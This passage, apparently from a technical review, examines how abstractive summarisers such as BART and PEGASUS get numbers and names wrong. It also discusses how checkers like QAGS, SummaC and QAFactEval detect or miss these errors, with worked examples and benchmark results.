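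With TConvS2S, the number of summaries containing a quantity rose by 26%, from 4,905 to 6,192. Zhao and colleagues consider this an improvement by HERMAN, because a summary can avoid wrong numbers by being vague. But each added number may be wrong, and they did not count how many were.

### "By 9.5%" and "to 9.5%"

In the human test, three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries. Each pair contained a summariser's first choice and HERMAN's choice, which were nearly identical except for one quantity. The volunteers saw the article and its reference summary, and picked the summary whose quantity was more faithful. They also judged three extra pairs, included to check that they were paying attention.

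All three volunteers agreed on 19 pairs and preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 of them. If HERMAN made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 18% of the time. The volunteers split two to one on the other 18 pairs, and the majority favoured HERMAN's choice in nine and the alternative in nine. The test is therefore weak evidence that HERMAN helps.

It does show how often there was no good candidate to choose, and re-ranking can't produce the right number if no candidate contains it. In 21 trials, at least two volunteers said that both summaries were equally unfaithful. In one of these trials, shares in the bookmaker Paddy Power Betfair had fallen "more than 5%", but the summaries gave 6% and 7%.

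*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a way to avoid this problem. A program finds names and quantities in the summary that don't appear in a similar form in the article, and replaces them to make new versions of the summary. A trained model then picks the best version, which may be the original. In the bookmaker example, this method could restore the 5%.

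It would probably not help with the insurance tax. In the summariser's first choice, car insurance premiums would increase by 9%, and in HERMAN's choice, by 9.5%. All three volunteers preferred the second, so it counts as one of HERMAN's 12 successes. But it is still false, even though the number matches the article exactly. The tax was rising from 6% to 9.5%, an increase of 3.5 percentage points. If insurers passed on the full increase, customers would pay about 3.3% more, since 109.5 / 106 is about 1.033.

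### Can the networks read numbers?

HERMAN is designed to detect wrong numbers after the summariser has written them. White (2022), in *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models*, looked for a cause of these errors inside the summariser. Networks such as BART have an encoder, which turns the article into lists of numbers called vectors, and a decoder, which writes the summary from those vectors. If the vectors don't preserve a quantity from the article, the decoder may lack the information to reproduce it correctly.

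White gave the encoders of eight summarisers short phrases such as "10.3%" and trained a small extra network, called a probe, to recover the value from the vectors. The encoders themselves stayed fixed. There were six tasks:

- reading a percentage
- reading basis points, which are hundredths of a percent
- reading large amounts such as "15.3 billion"
- finding both ends of a range
- adding two numbers
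- naming the unit, out of 173 possibilities

White ran each task with numbers up to 99.9 and again with numbers up to 999.9, and compared the encoders with an ordinary BERT, an untrained BERT and random vectors. On percentages up to 99.9, the probe's typical error was 4.6 with ProphetNet, the best summariser, compared with 9.4 with random vectors and 11.7 with a version of T5. The summariser did worse than random vectors in 20 of the 96 combinations of summariser, task and range, though sometimes by a tiny margin.

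The random vectors are a much stronger baseline than chance, although White treats them as a measure of it. The probe named the right unit 99.5% of the time with these vectors, while guessing among 173 units would succeed about 0.6% of the time. The vectors must therefore identify the words, even though they carry no learned meaning. An encoder that scores lower than they do may still have information about numbers.

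Some of the worst scores may come from problems with the probes rather than the models. For the BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail, the probe correctly identified 99.1% of the units when the numbers went up to 99.9, but only 44.3% when they went up to 999.9. The unit doesn't depend on the number in front of it, so a drop that large suggests that some of the probes didn't train properly.

White also assumed, without testing it, that summarisers with poor scores make more number errors, and left this for others to confirm. A network can copy "9.5%" without encoding its value, and one that does encode the value can still write "by 9.5%" instead of "to 9.5%".

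Later work proposes other causes. *Benford's Curse* (2025) traces wrong numbers from large language models to digits over-represented in their training data. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) questions the common assumption that further training on financial text makes a model's figures more reliable as well as its style more professional.

### When the right number is not in the article

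A summary may need a number that the article never states. One news story says that at least nine St. Louis officers and a Highway Patrol trooper were injured in a protest, under the headline "10 Cops Injured in St. Louis". A checker that only looks for matching numbers would reject that headline.

The example comes from Qian, Zhang and colleagues' *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales* (2025). They trained a language model to write down the topic, the people and organisations, the numbers and any calculation before another model wrote the headline. They tested this method on NumHG, a set of news stories whose headlines all contain numbers. *NumHG* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, calls wrong numerals a key factor in faulty headlines.

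Annotators had marked how each headline's number follows from its story, so errors can be compared across operations. The table gives the share of headlines in which the system's number differed from the one in the reference.

| Operation | Headlines | BART | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2,494 | 23% | 19% |
| Rounding | 133 | 61% | 48% |
| Adding | 76 | 79% | 61% |
| Subtracting | 89 | 97% | 75% |
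| Dividing | 28 | 96% | 93% |

Arithmetic is harder than copying, but it is rare. Copying accounts for 62% of the headlines and, despite its lower error rate, about 46% of BART's mismatches.

These mismatches aren't all factual errors, because a headline can give a different number that is also true. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, matched the reference number in only 21% of the NumHG headlines and 6% of a selection of XSum summaries. The model is very unlikely to have been wrong in all of the other 94% of XSum cases, and must often have mentioned another number or none.

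On the XSum selection, Qian and colleagues' system matched 39% of the numbers and BART matched 29%. Low scores are expected there because so many of the reference numbers are missing from the articles. Writing down the topic and the people involved helped more than writing down the calculation on XSum, but less on NumHG. Choosing what to count may therefore be the larger problem on XSum.

### How close is close enough?

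Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a score for quantities that allows for calculation and rounding. It accepts a number that is identical to one in the source, is within 5% of one, or follows from the source by arithmetic. It also accepts dates expressed in different ways, such as "last Tuesday" and the date itself. It uses the words around a number only to break ties when several numbers match.

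By these rules, a crowd of 12,900 passes for 12,400, because the difference is only 4%. "By 9.5%" passes too.

The score also depends on the reference summary. It combines five factors, each between 0 and 1:

score = (e^a + e^b) / (e^a + e^b + e^c + e^d + e^f)

Here a measures the numbers shared by the summary and the reference, and b measures those that also appear in the source. The other three are meant to capture invented numbers, numbers the summary takes from the source, and numbers missing from the summary. An invented number that also appears in the reference therefore raises the score, which is a serious drawback on XSum.

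The highest possible score is 2e / (2e + 3), or about 0.64, when a and b are 1 and the rest are 0. But the paper gives one summary with a correct percentage a score of 0.95, higher than its formula can produce.

The score agreed only weakly with human ratings. Across 16 summarisers, it had a correlation of 0.39 with an average of four ratings, which included fluency and relevance. The correlation with the rating for consistency with the source was only 0.07, and it was 0.08 on individual summaries.

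Katwe and colleagues also estimate that quantities account for 19.3% of the errors in news summaries and 39.2% in financial ones. Their collection included summaries in which they had deliberately swapped numbers, so these shares may not reflect ordinary output. In the BBC's test of four AI assistants, Nieman Lab reported, 19% of the answers that drew on BBC articles introduced factual errors, but that figure doesn't separate wrong numbers and dates from other false statements.

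Language models acting as judges also have trouble detecting numbers that are only slightly wrong. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) changed the numbers in true claims from fact-checking sites and asked models whether the evidence supported the claims. GPT-4o rejected 90.6% of the claims when a random number with the same number of digits replaced the original, but only 73.2% when the new number was 10% too high and written in words. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rejection rate fell similarly, from 96.7% to 83.6%, while GPT-5's fell much less, from 89.2% to 86.4%. Writing the correct number in words barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy on true claims, so the wording did not cause its lower rejection rate.

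In one case, a model treated $330,000 as a minor departure from $300,000, but judged the difference significant when its prompt included examples of altered numbers. Such examples can also make a model too strict. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B accepted 74% of correct roundings without the examples and 59% with them.

### Planted numbers and borrowed ones

Some results for recent models are less discouraging. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries of novels, using texts of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Some of the errors come from ordinary machine summaries. The researchers created others by having language models rewrite human summaries to include a chosen kind of mistake. In one example, an examination hall held more than 20,600 candidates according to the source, but more than 26,000 according to the altered summary.

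Wrong numbers were among the easiest errors to detect. GPT-5.2 found 82.8% of them, compared with 36.3% of errors in the order of events. A detection counted only if the model's explanation identified the actual mistake. Two people who checked part of the test agreed perfectly on number errors and slightly less well on order errors.

But the benchmark also contains a mistake much like the one about the volcano. In a Chinese historical novel, an emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion in the city of Le'an, while another 70,000 go to a separate war in what is now Vietnam. The summary says the emperor sent 70,000 troops to put down the rebellion. DeepSeek-v4 found no errors in this summary and gave it five out of five.

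The researchers chose this one case to illustrate a failure, so it is not evidence of how often models miss such errors. It does suggest why a high detection rate for altered numbers may be misleading. A model can detect the error in "26,000" because the source gives a different capacity for the hall. But "70,000" does appear in the novel, so detecting that error requires recognizing that those troops went somewhere else.

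## Names absent from the article: false ones and true ones

Names are easier to look up in an article than numbers, which writers round, convert or spell out. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) used this to test summaries by counting how many of the names in a summary also occur in the article. The test can't detect a misused name, such as a losing team presented as the winner. It also counts true names as errors if they aren't in the article, and such additions are common. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked the names, dates and numbers that BART had added to summaries of BBC articles and found that about half were true.

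### Counting the names

Nan and colleagues' measure is

entity precision = names in the summary that occur in the article / all names in the summary

A named-entity tool finds the names, including those of people, places, organisations, nationalities and events. Nan and colleagues left out dates and numbers because these take too many forms to match reliably. They counted a name of several words as present if any part of it, apart from words such as "the", was in the article, so "Barack Obama" matched an article that mentioned only "Obama".

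One of BART's summaries compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with those in the UK. The article never mentions the UK, so the entity precision is 2/3, or 67%. The five faulty match summaries score as follows, if the tool recognises "cup semi-final" as an event:

| Summary | Names | Entity precision |
|---|---|---|
| (a) teams exchanged | Easton, Northfield | 2/2 = 100% |
| (b) 3-2 instead of 3-1 | Northfield, Easton | 2/2 = 100% |
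| (c) goals credited to Lind | Marta Lind, Northfield, Easton | 3/3 = 100% |
| (d) invented semi-final | Northfield, Easton, cup semi-final | 2/3 = 67% |
| (e) true remark about the champions | Northfield, Easton | 2/2 = 100% |

The measure detects the invented semi-final but gives a perfect score to the examples with swapped teams and misplaced goals. In these errors the names are right but the relation between them is wrong, and Nan and colleagues left them to later work. The remark in (e) passes only because "league champions" is a description rather than a name.

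Loose matching also misses some invented names. A PtGen summary stating that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor of London scores 100%, because "UKIP", "Goldsmith" and "London" are all in the article. Nan and colleagues checked the matching by hand on ten summaries and found no mistakes, but these were reference summaries written by journalists, who are unlikely to merge two politicians into one.

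### Filtering the training data by name

By this measure, about 79% of the names in XSum's references occur in the article, compared with 97% in CNN/DailyMail. Before training, Nan and colleagues deleted every reference sentence that contained an absent name. Since an XSum reference has only one sentence, deleting it removed the whole training pair. This left 135,155 of XSum's 203,540 pairs, or 66%.

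CNN/DailyMail lost 321 of its 287,112 pairs. Guo and colleagues' filter kept 54% of that dataset because it always drops the lowest-scoring pairs, no matter how good the references are.

BART's entity precision was 98.2% after training on the filtered XSum data, compared with 93.6% after training on all of it. ROUGE-1 hardly changed, falling from 45.6 to 45.4. A summariser can raise its precision by leaving out names, and the new coffee summary, about people with a particular gene, contains none. But this can't explain much of the gain, because the summaries still included 79.6% of the names in the references, compared with 80.3% before.

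However, the test was easier than ordinary XSum. It covered only the 7,574 of 11,299 test articles whose references also passed the filter. Nan and colleagues excluded the rest because the scoring could have credited a network for reproducing an unsupported name from the reference. Journalists used outside names when summarizing the excluded articles, so networks may also be most likely to add outside names to summaries of those articles.

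Nan and colleagues also trained BART to write a list of the important names before the summary. Together with filtering, this raised precision to 99.0% but lowered ROUGE-1 to 43.4.

### Copying a name in one step

A network normally writes a name piece by piece, so it can begin with one person's first name and end with another's surname. SpanCopy, which Xiao and Carenini (2022) describe in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, lets it copy a whole name from the article at once. At each position in the summary:

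1. The network scores every entry in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. It also scores every name in the article. The vector for a name is the average of the vectors for its tokens.
3. A gate produces a number p between 0 and 1, which estimates whether a copied name should come next. The network multiplies the vocabulary scores by 1 − p and the name scores by p.
4. It turns all the scores into one set of probabilities, in which each option's share is proportional to e raised to its score.

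Suppose the best word scores 5 and the best name scores 4. If p is 0.8, the scores become 1.0 and 3.2, and the name is about nine times as likely as the word. If p is 0.2, they become 4.0 and 0.8, and the word is about 25 times as likely as the name.

Xiao and Carenini added the SpanCopy mechanism to PEGASUS, a summariser similar to BART. In a summary of an article about Americans stranded in Yemen, ordinary PEGASUS named the CNN correspondent Ivan Watson, who isn't in the article. They suspect that the model picked up his name from other reports on Yemen in its training data. The summary produced with SpanCopy didn't mention him.

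On XSum articles whose references contain no absent names, SpanCopy raised entity precision from 77.3% to 84.3%. On the full dataset, precision rose only from 41.2% to 41.9%, probably because the network was trained on references in which most names can't be copied from the article. By Xiao and Carenini's count, only 40% of the names in XSum's references occur in the articles. Nan and colleagues match names less strictly and count 79% for the same references, so comparing entity precision between papers is risky.

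SpanCopy can still put a correctly copied name in the wrong place, as in (a) and (c).

### Probability with and without the article

Filtering and copying both treat a name absent from the article as an error, but Cao and colleagues wanted to keep absent names that are correct. In their main example, an article on the migrant crisis refers to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, although the article gives neither.

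To separate true additions from false ones, they hide a name in the summary and compute two probabilities for it:

prior = P(name | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(name | rest of the summary, article)

For a name of several tokens, the prior and the posterior are each the product of the token probabilities. The prior comes from BART without further training. For the posterior, Cao and colleagues hid one name in each XSum reference and trained another copy of BART to restore it from the article and the rest of the reference. They reasoned that the article should provide no evidence for a false name, so the name's posterior would be barely higher than its prior. *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (2021) applies a similar idea to whole summaries, estimating the article's effect on a summary separately from the effect of general language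 patterns.

A nearest-neighbour classifier then represents each name as a point whose coordinates are the prior, the posterior, and a 1 or 0 for whether the name appears in the article. It gives a new name the majority label of the 20 closest names that people have labelled. One version predicts whether the article supports the name, and another predicts whether the name is true.

Suppose a summary adds a stadium to the match report: "Northfield beat Easton 3-1 at Mill Lane." Northfield do play at Mill Lane, while Castle Park belongs to another club, and the report mentions neither ground. With invented probabilities, the classifier might work like this:

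| Name | In the report? | Prior | Posterior | False names among the 20 nearest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | yes | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 | true |
| Mill Lane | no | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 | 6 | true |
| Castle Park | no | 0.04 | 0.03 | 17 | false |

The report doesn't mention the Mill Lane ground, so the posterior for the name can't come from the report alone. It comes largely from training, which included other BBC stories about Northfield. Cao and colleagues found evidence of this when they computed posteriors with a network trained on CNN/DailyMail instead of XSum. Many true additions that had a high posterior under the XSum network had a very low one under the CNN/DailyMail network, given the same article.

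The classifier therefore favors names that fit what the BBC used to report. This usually helps, but facts can change after the training data was collected. Juncker left office in 2019, so a network trained on articles from 2010 to 2017 could still call him president.

### What the labels showed

Cao and colleagues used BART to summarise 800 XSum articles. Five people, two of whom wrote the paper, labelled the 2,838 names, dates and numbers in the summaries. They used Wikipedia and Google to check anything the article did not support. Their labels agreed closely (Fleiss's kappa of 0.81).

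| Label | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,921 | 67.69% | Edinburgh Zoo, which the article names |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.54% | Cardiff, where a dog walker found a chameleon in a park |
| Unsupported and false | 421 | 14.83% | "Waverley" as the name of the café in the 2014 Sydney siege |
| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.94% | Swansea, a victim's home town, as the site of a power station |

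Cao and colleagues left out the 55 intrinsic errors, so the classifier did not have to handle them. On held-out examples, it correctly judged whether a name was true 90.95% of the time, compared with 81.25% for treating every absent name as false.

That comparison overstates the classifier's advantage, which is closer to six percentage points than ten. Without the intrinsic errors, 2,362 of the 2,783 labelled names are true, so a program that called every name true would be right about 85% of the time. When the classifier had to sort names into supported, true additions and false additions, it recognised only 56% of the false additions, and 61% of the names it labelled as true additions were labelled correctly.

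The probabilities help only in judging whether a name is true. In deciding whether the article supported a name, the classifier was right 93.09% of the time, almost the same as the 92.93% for checking whether the name appeared in the article. Most of the help came from the posterior, although the original argument was about the difference between the posterior and the prior. The posterior averaged 0.76 for supported names, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. Leaving it out lowered the classifier's F1 on truth from 81.8% to 70.3%, while leaving out the prior lowered it only to 80.1%.

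### Penalising names the network could not know

Cao and colleagues then used the classifier to train a summariser by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to produce words that bring a high reward. They ran the classifier on every name in XSum's training references. They gave each name classified as false a penalty of 2 or 4, and every other word a reward equal to the probability that an ordinary summariser gave it. A word's total also included the rewards of the words after it, so the penalty discouraged phrases leading up to a false name.

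| Training | ROUGE-1 | Names absent from the article | DAE score | True names, according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.1 | 42.0% | 34.6 | 82.8% |
| Loss truncation, dropping 70% | 42.7 | 40.6% | 38.8 | 84.1% |
| Penalty of 2 | 44.6 | 37.2% | 37.3 | 90.1% |
| Penalty of 4 | 43.0 | 32.8% | 40.8 | 92.5% |

The last column is weak evidence because the classifier that measured the improvement was also used to set the rewards. DAE, which checks grammatical links, is independent of that classifier. On DAE, the larger penalty scores two points higher than loss truncation at about the same ROUGE-1. But DAE measures faithfulness to the article, so its score can't show that the remaining additions are true.

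The method probably works because it teaches the network not to guess at details it could not predict from the article or from its earlier training. The method calls the penalised words "non-factual", but BBC journalists wrote the references, so most of the penalised names must have been true. The classifier called them false because the network had no way to predict them, and penalising them is sensible even though the labels are wrong.

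### Half true, or less than a tenth?

Excluding intrinsic errors, 441 of BART's 862 additions (51%) were true. Including them lowers the share to 48%. Maynez and colleagues had concluded that over 90% of hallucinations from their best system were false. The results are compatible because the studies differed in what they tested and how they counted.

BART is stronger than any of the four systems in the 2020 study and had more general training. The unit of counting also matters, since Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries. If each addition independently has a 51% chance of being true, a summary with two additions is entirely true 26% of the time, and one with three 13%.

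The labelling was also mostly stricter in Maynez and colleagues' study. They counted every kind of unsupported wording, including misused material from the article, and accepted a summary as true only if all three annotators did. Cao and colleagues looked only at names, dates and numbers, so an invented event described in ordinary words did not count against BART. However, they applied one stricter rule, labelling an addition false if they could find nothing about it online. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

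### Should a summary add what the article leaves out?

Maynez and colleagues defend true additions as something good writers make. They note that an engaging sports report reflects an understanding of the game. "European Commission President" helps a reader who has never heard of Juncker more than "Mr" does. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, add that true but unsupported names are common in the datasets. They regard these names as world knowledge that writers use to connect people and ideas, not as flaws in the data.

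*TRUE* (2022), a study that re-tests automatic checkers, requires a text to be faithful to its source whether or not it is correct about the world. It argues that what counts as true depends on a person's knowledge, values and beliefs, while anyone can compare a summary with its article. Xiao and Carenini apply this rule even to an almost harmless addition. The article placed a statue campaign in Portsmouth, and PEGASUS's summary placed it in Hampshire. They count "Hampshire" as an inconsistency even though Portsmouth is in Hampshire.

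The argument from subjectivity is weaker for names than for other claims. Cao and colleagues' annotators agreed very well on which additions were true, and whether a park is in Cardiff doesn't depend on anyone's values. The argument would be stronger if a summary added an explanation of who was to blame for a war.

A better argument for strictness is that no one can yet reliably separate true additions from false ones. Readers who accept BART's unsupported names would accept about as many false ones as true ones, and about two in five of the additions the classifier labels true are false. A publisher could have an editor check every addition, but that takes more time than removing them. This argument would be weaker for a summariser whose additions were nearly always correct, the kind FaithBench labels "benign".

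XSum also makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because its articles lack their first sentence, where a journalist would normally introduce "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Given the full article, BART could have included his title and still been faithful. Cao and colleagues provide a rough indication of how often this happens. Of 7,358 names that were absent from the article but that their classifier labelled true, 50.5% appeared in the reference, and so in the BBC's original text. The share was 12.7% for names the classifier labelled false.

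### Replacing a name in the article

A network that can add true facts learned in training can also replace details from the article with learned information. Researchers test for this by changing a name in the article and checking whether the summary uses the new name or the original.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, which state each person's nationality, and changed only the person's name, replacing it with one from another country. In one case, they changed the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard to Naoki Tsukahara. The text still said he was from France, but BART's summary said he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father.

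The table shows the share of summaries that gave the nationality associated with the inserted name instead of the nationality in the text. Both networks were trained on XSum.

| Origin of the inserted name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% |

PEGASUS made fewer of these errors than BART, largely because it copied more text from the article, in runs of about eight or nine tokens compared with BART's two. The pattern across continents was similar for both models.

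The inserted names also came from Wikipedia, so the networks might have memorized the individuals. To test this, Ladhak and colleagues repeated the experiment with names from another source. BART's error rate was still 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French. BART seems to have learned to associate certain kinds of name with certain countries. When they had it complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of …" without an article, it gave the expected country for 71% of Asian names but only 14% of names from the Americas. It also tended to make more summary errors for the countries on which it did better in this task, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80.

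Training only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network cut the error rate for Asian names from 27.1% to 12.8%. *AdvSumm* (2025) repeats the test and reports that adversarial training also lowered BART's error rates for Asian nationalities, although the rates rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, extended the test to names of all kinds in news stories. They replaced a name in both the article and its reference, then measured

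difference = P(original name | original article) − P(new name | altered article)

Both probabilities also depend on the words before the name in the reference. If a network gives "Turkey" a probability of 0.90 with the original article and its replacement 0.20 with the altered article, the difference is 0.70. The difference is zero for a network that follows the article equally well in both cases.

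In one version of the test on XSum, the difference for ordinary PEGASUS was 0.73. Nan and colleagues' filtering reduced it to 0.68. Training the network to prefer faithful summaries over corrupted ones left the difference at 0.73, although it slightly improved faithfulness on unaltered articles. Song and colleagues then added altered articles equal to a tenth of the original training set, and the difference fell to 0.13. These values don't describe ordinary news, because the test used only names for which the network already strongly favoured the original.

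The test takes the strict position in the dispute over true additions, counting them as errors. In an article about the arrest of a Canadian woman in the town of Kars over Facebook posts about President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Song and colleagues changed "Turkey" to "Portballintrae", a village in Northern Ireland. Ordinary BART wrote that she was charged with insulting the president of Turkey, the country a well-informed reader would infer from the remaining names. The network trained on altered articles wrote that police had arrested her in Portballintrae, which is faithful to the altered article but false.

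Song and colleagues tested only PEGASUS and BART, and leave large language models to future research. These models still add and alter names. In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count an entity as invented only if it is in neither the article nor the reference summary, so they don't penalize background that the reference also supplies.

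One of their examples resembles the invented semi-final in (d). An English article mentioned that the football club Hibs would play Falkirk in the semi-finals of the Scottish Cup. A model's German summary was correct, but its Hungarian summary placed the match in the final, and its Turkish summary placed it in the semi-final of the "Champions Cup". If translated back into English, both wrong names would pass Nan and colleagues' test because the article contains the word "cup".

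## AggreFact: re-testing the checkers on newer summarisers

Looking up names in the article cannot catch a summary that misuses them, such as "Easton beat Northfield 3-1". Two families of checker compare what the summary and the article say about the names. One generates questions from the summary and tries to answer them from the article. The other tests whether each article sentence entails each summary sentence. By the end of 2021, the best of these checkers had a balanced accuracy of 74% to 78% on a benchmark of six datasets.

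Many of the summaries in that benchmark came from outdated systems. Tang and colleagues merged nine labelled datasets into AggreFact and sorted the summaries by the age of the system that produced them. On CNN/DailyMail, the leading question-answering checker scored 80.3% on summaries from the oldest systems but 61.6% on those from the newest.

### Asking both texts the same questions

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a checker called QAGS, which has four steps:

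1. A language tool picks out names and other noun phrases in the summary. Each of these will be the answer to a question.
2. A BART network writes questions to fit the answers, and the program keeps the 20 most probable.
3. A BERT network answers each question twice, once from the article and once from the summary. It can also reply that a text contains no answer.
4. The program measures how many words each pair of answers shares, using F1, and averages the results.

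In one example, a rugby summary says that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. The article mentions Sinfield only because he is retiring. QAGS's question-answering network, when asked who scored their first try of the season, answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, so QAGS caught an error that a search for names would miss.

The network makes most of its mistakes when it answers from the article. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions about XSum summaries by hand and found that it had answered 32.5% wrongly from the article, compared with 1.75% from the summary. In another 8%, both answers were right but worded differently. For instance, the network answered that archaeologists had found mummified birds in "six separate catacombs" when using the article and in "ancient Egypt" when using the summary. These answers scored zero because they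 share no words.

FEQA, Durmus and colleagues' checker, works in much the same way, but it uses the phrase it took from the summary as the summary's answer instead of running the network to find it again. In a manual check of 100 questions, the network answered 78% correctly.

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) uses questions from the summary to test whether the article supports it, and questions from the article to test whether the summary covers the important points. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts. Combining them suits a general measure of quality better than a test of faithfulness. On CNN/DailyMail summaries that experts had rated for consistency with the article, the support part alone had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings, and the coverage part 0.31. The combined version that Tang and colleagues later tested had 0.44.

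In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) went back to asking questions only from the summary, and varied one component at a time to see which mattered. Their best version scored 77.5% on validation data. Asking only about names lowered this to 66.4%, probably because the average summary had just three of them. Requiring answers to match exactly, instead of having a trained network compare their meanings, lowered it to 68.4%. Swapping the question-answering network lowered the score by at most 1.8 points, although every variant still used the same strong network to detect unanswerable questions.

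### Comparing sentence with sentence

Entailment models did badly in early tests of summaries. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, argued that the models had been reading texts of the wrong length, since they learn from pairs of single sentences. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a whole article entailed a three-sentence summary, although the article did not support the last sentence. When they split both texts into sentences and ran the model on every pair, the error became obvious:

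| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of their checker, SummaC-ZS, averages the highest numbers from each column, which gives 0.67 here. Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

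One mistaken high number can distort SummaC-ZS's score, so a second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column. It counts how many numbers fall into each of 50 ranges, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score for the sentence. The layer has so few parameters that 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples were enough to train it. On the six-dataset benchmark, SummaC-Conv scored 74.4%, SummaC-ZS 72.1% and QuestEval 69.4%. Both versions processed over 430 articles a minute, compared with 23 for QuestEval.

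### The exchanged teams again

For "Easton beat Northfield 3-1", a question-answering checker might generate these questions:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the match report, if the network reads it properly | Answer if the network goes by the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who beat Northfield? | Easton | no answer | Easton |
| Who did Easton beat? | Northfield | no answer | Northfield |
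| What was the score? | 3-1 | 3-1 | 3-1 |

A network that answers correctly from the report gives the summary a score of 1/3. One that picks the likeliest phrase gives it a perfect score, because the two teams are the only ones named in the report. Fabbri and colleagues describe this weakness, which affects any misused name. They address it by giving a question zero whenever the network classifies it as unanswerable from the article. Without that rule, QAFactEval's validation score fell from 77.5% to 72.1%.

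A sentence-level entailment checker would compare the summary with each of the report's three sentences. If the model correctly distinguishes the winner from the loser, the scores might be 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and the summary fails. But the report's first sentence has nearly the same words as the summary, and Durmus and colleagues found that an entailment model could not distinguish faithful sentences from unfaithful ones when both overlapped heavily with the article. If the model gives that pair 0.90, SummaC-ZS will use that score and pass the summary. Laban and colleagues' default model was trained partly on pairs of sentences with small but important differences, which should make this error less likely.

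Both families can also reject a faithful summary. "Ruiz scored two as Northfield won" combines two sentences of the report, and neither entails it alone. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but pairing each summary sentence with two article sentences at a time raised the overall benchmark score only from 74.4% to 74.7%. QAGS would have trouble with the wording instead, because "Ruiz" and "Ana Ruiz" have an F1 of 0.67, and "two" and "twice" have an F1 of zero.

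Averaging is also a problem, because a single error counts for less in a longer summary. *TRUE* gives an example about the French politician François Fillon. Police had questioned Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, but the summary changed this to claims that she "worked illegally". Most questions about the summary had the same answer in both texts, so its score was high.

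Ramprasad (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, exploited a similar weakness by adding harmless sentences with no content to summaries, which raised the scores that most checkers gave them. In the SummaC table above, an extra sentence scoring 0.95 would raise the average from 0.67 to 0.74 without correcting anything.

### Sorting the summaries by age

AggreFact includes the annotations of Maynez and colleagues, FRANK, FactCC's test set and the judgements collected for QAGS. Tang and colleagues sorted the systems that produced the summaries into three groups. The old group is mostly pre-Transformer networks, such as PtGen. The second group, early Transformers, includes BertSum and BertS2S. The newest group consists of BART, PEGASUS and T5, which had much more general training before they learned to summarise. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

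| | CNN/DailyMail: old | CNN/DailyMail: early Transformers | CNN/DailyMail: newest | XSum: old | XSum: early Transformers | XSum: newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test summaries | 2,166 | 375 | 559 | 430 | 423 | 558 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
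| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |

On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval drops from first place on the old systems to fourth on the newest. SummaC-Conv declines less and ranks first on the newest. QuestEval hardly changes, but only because it did poorly on the old systems too. Tang and colleagues attribute the general decline to newer systems making subtler mistakes than the obvious ones old systems made. Ramprasad's results fit this explanation. A simple classifier separated summaries that can be judged by surface features from those that need closer reading, and every checker did much worse on the harder group.

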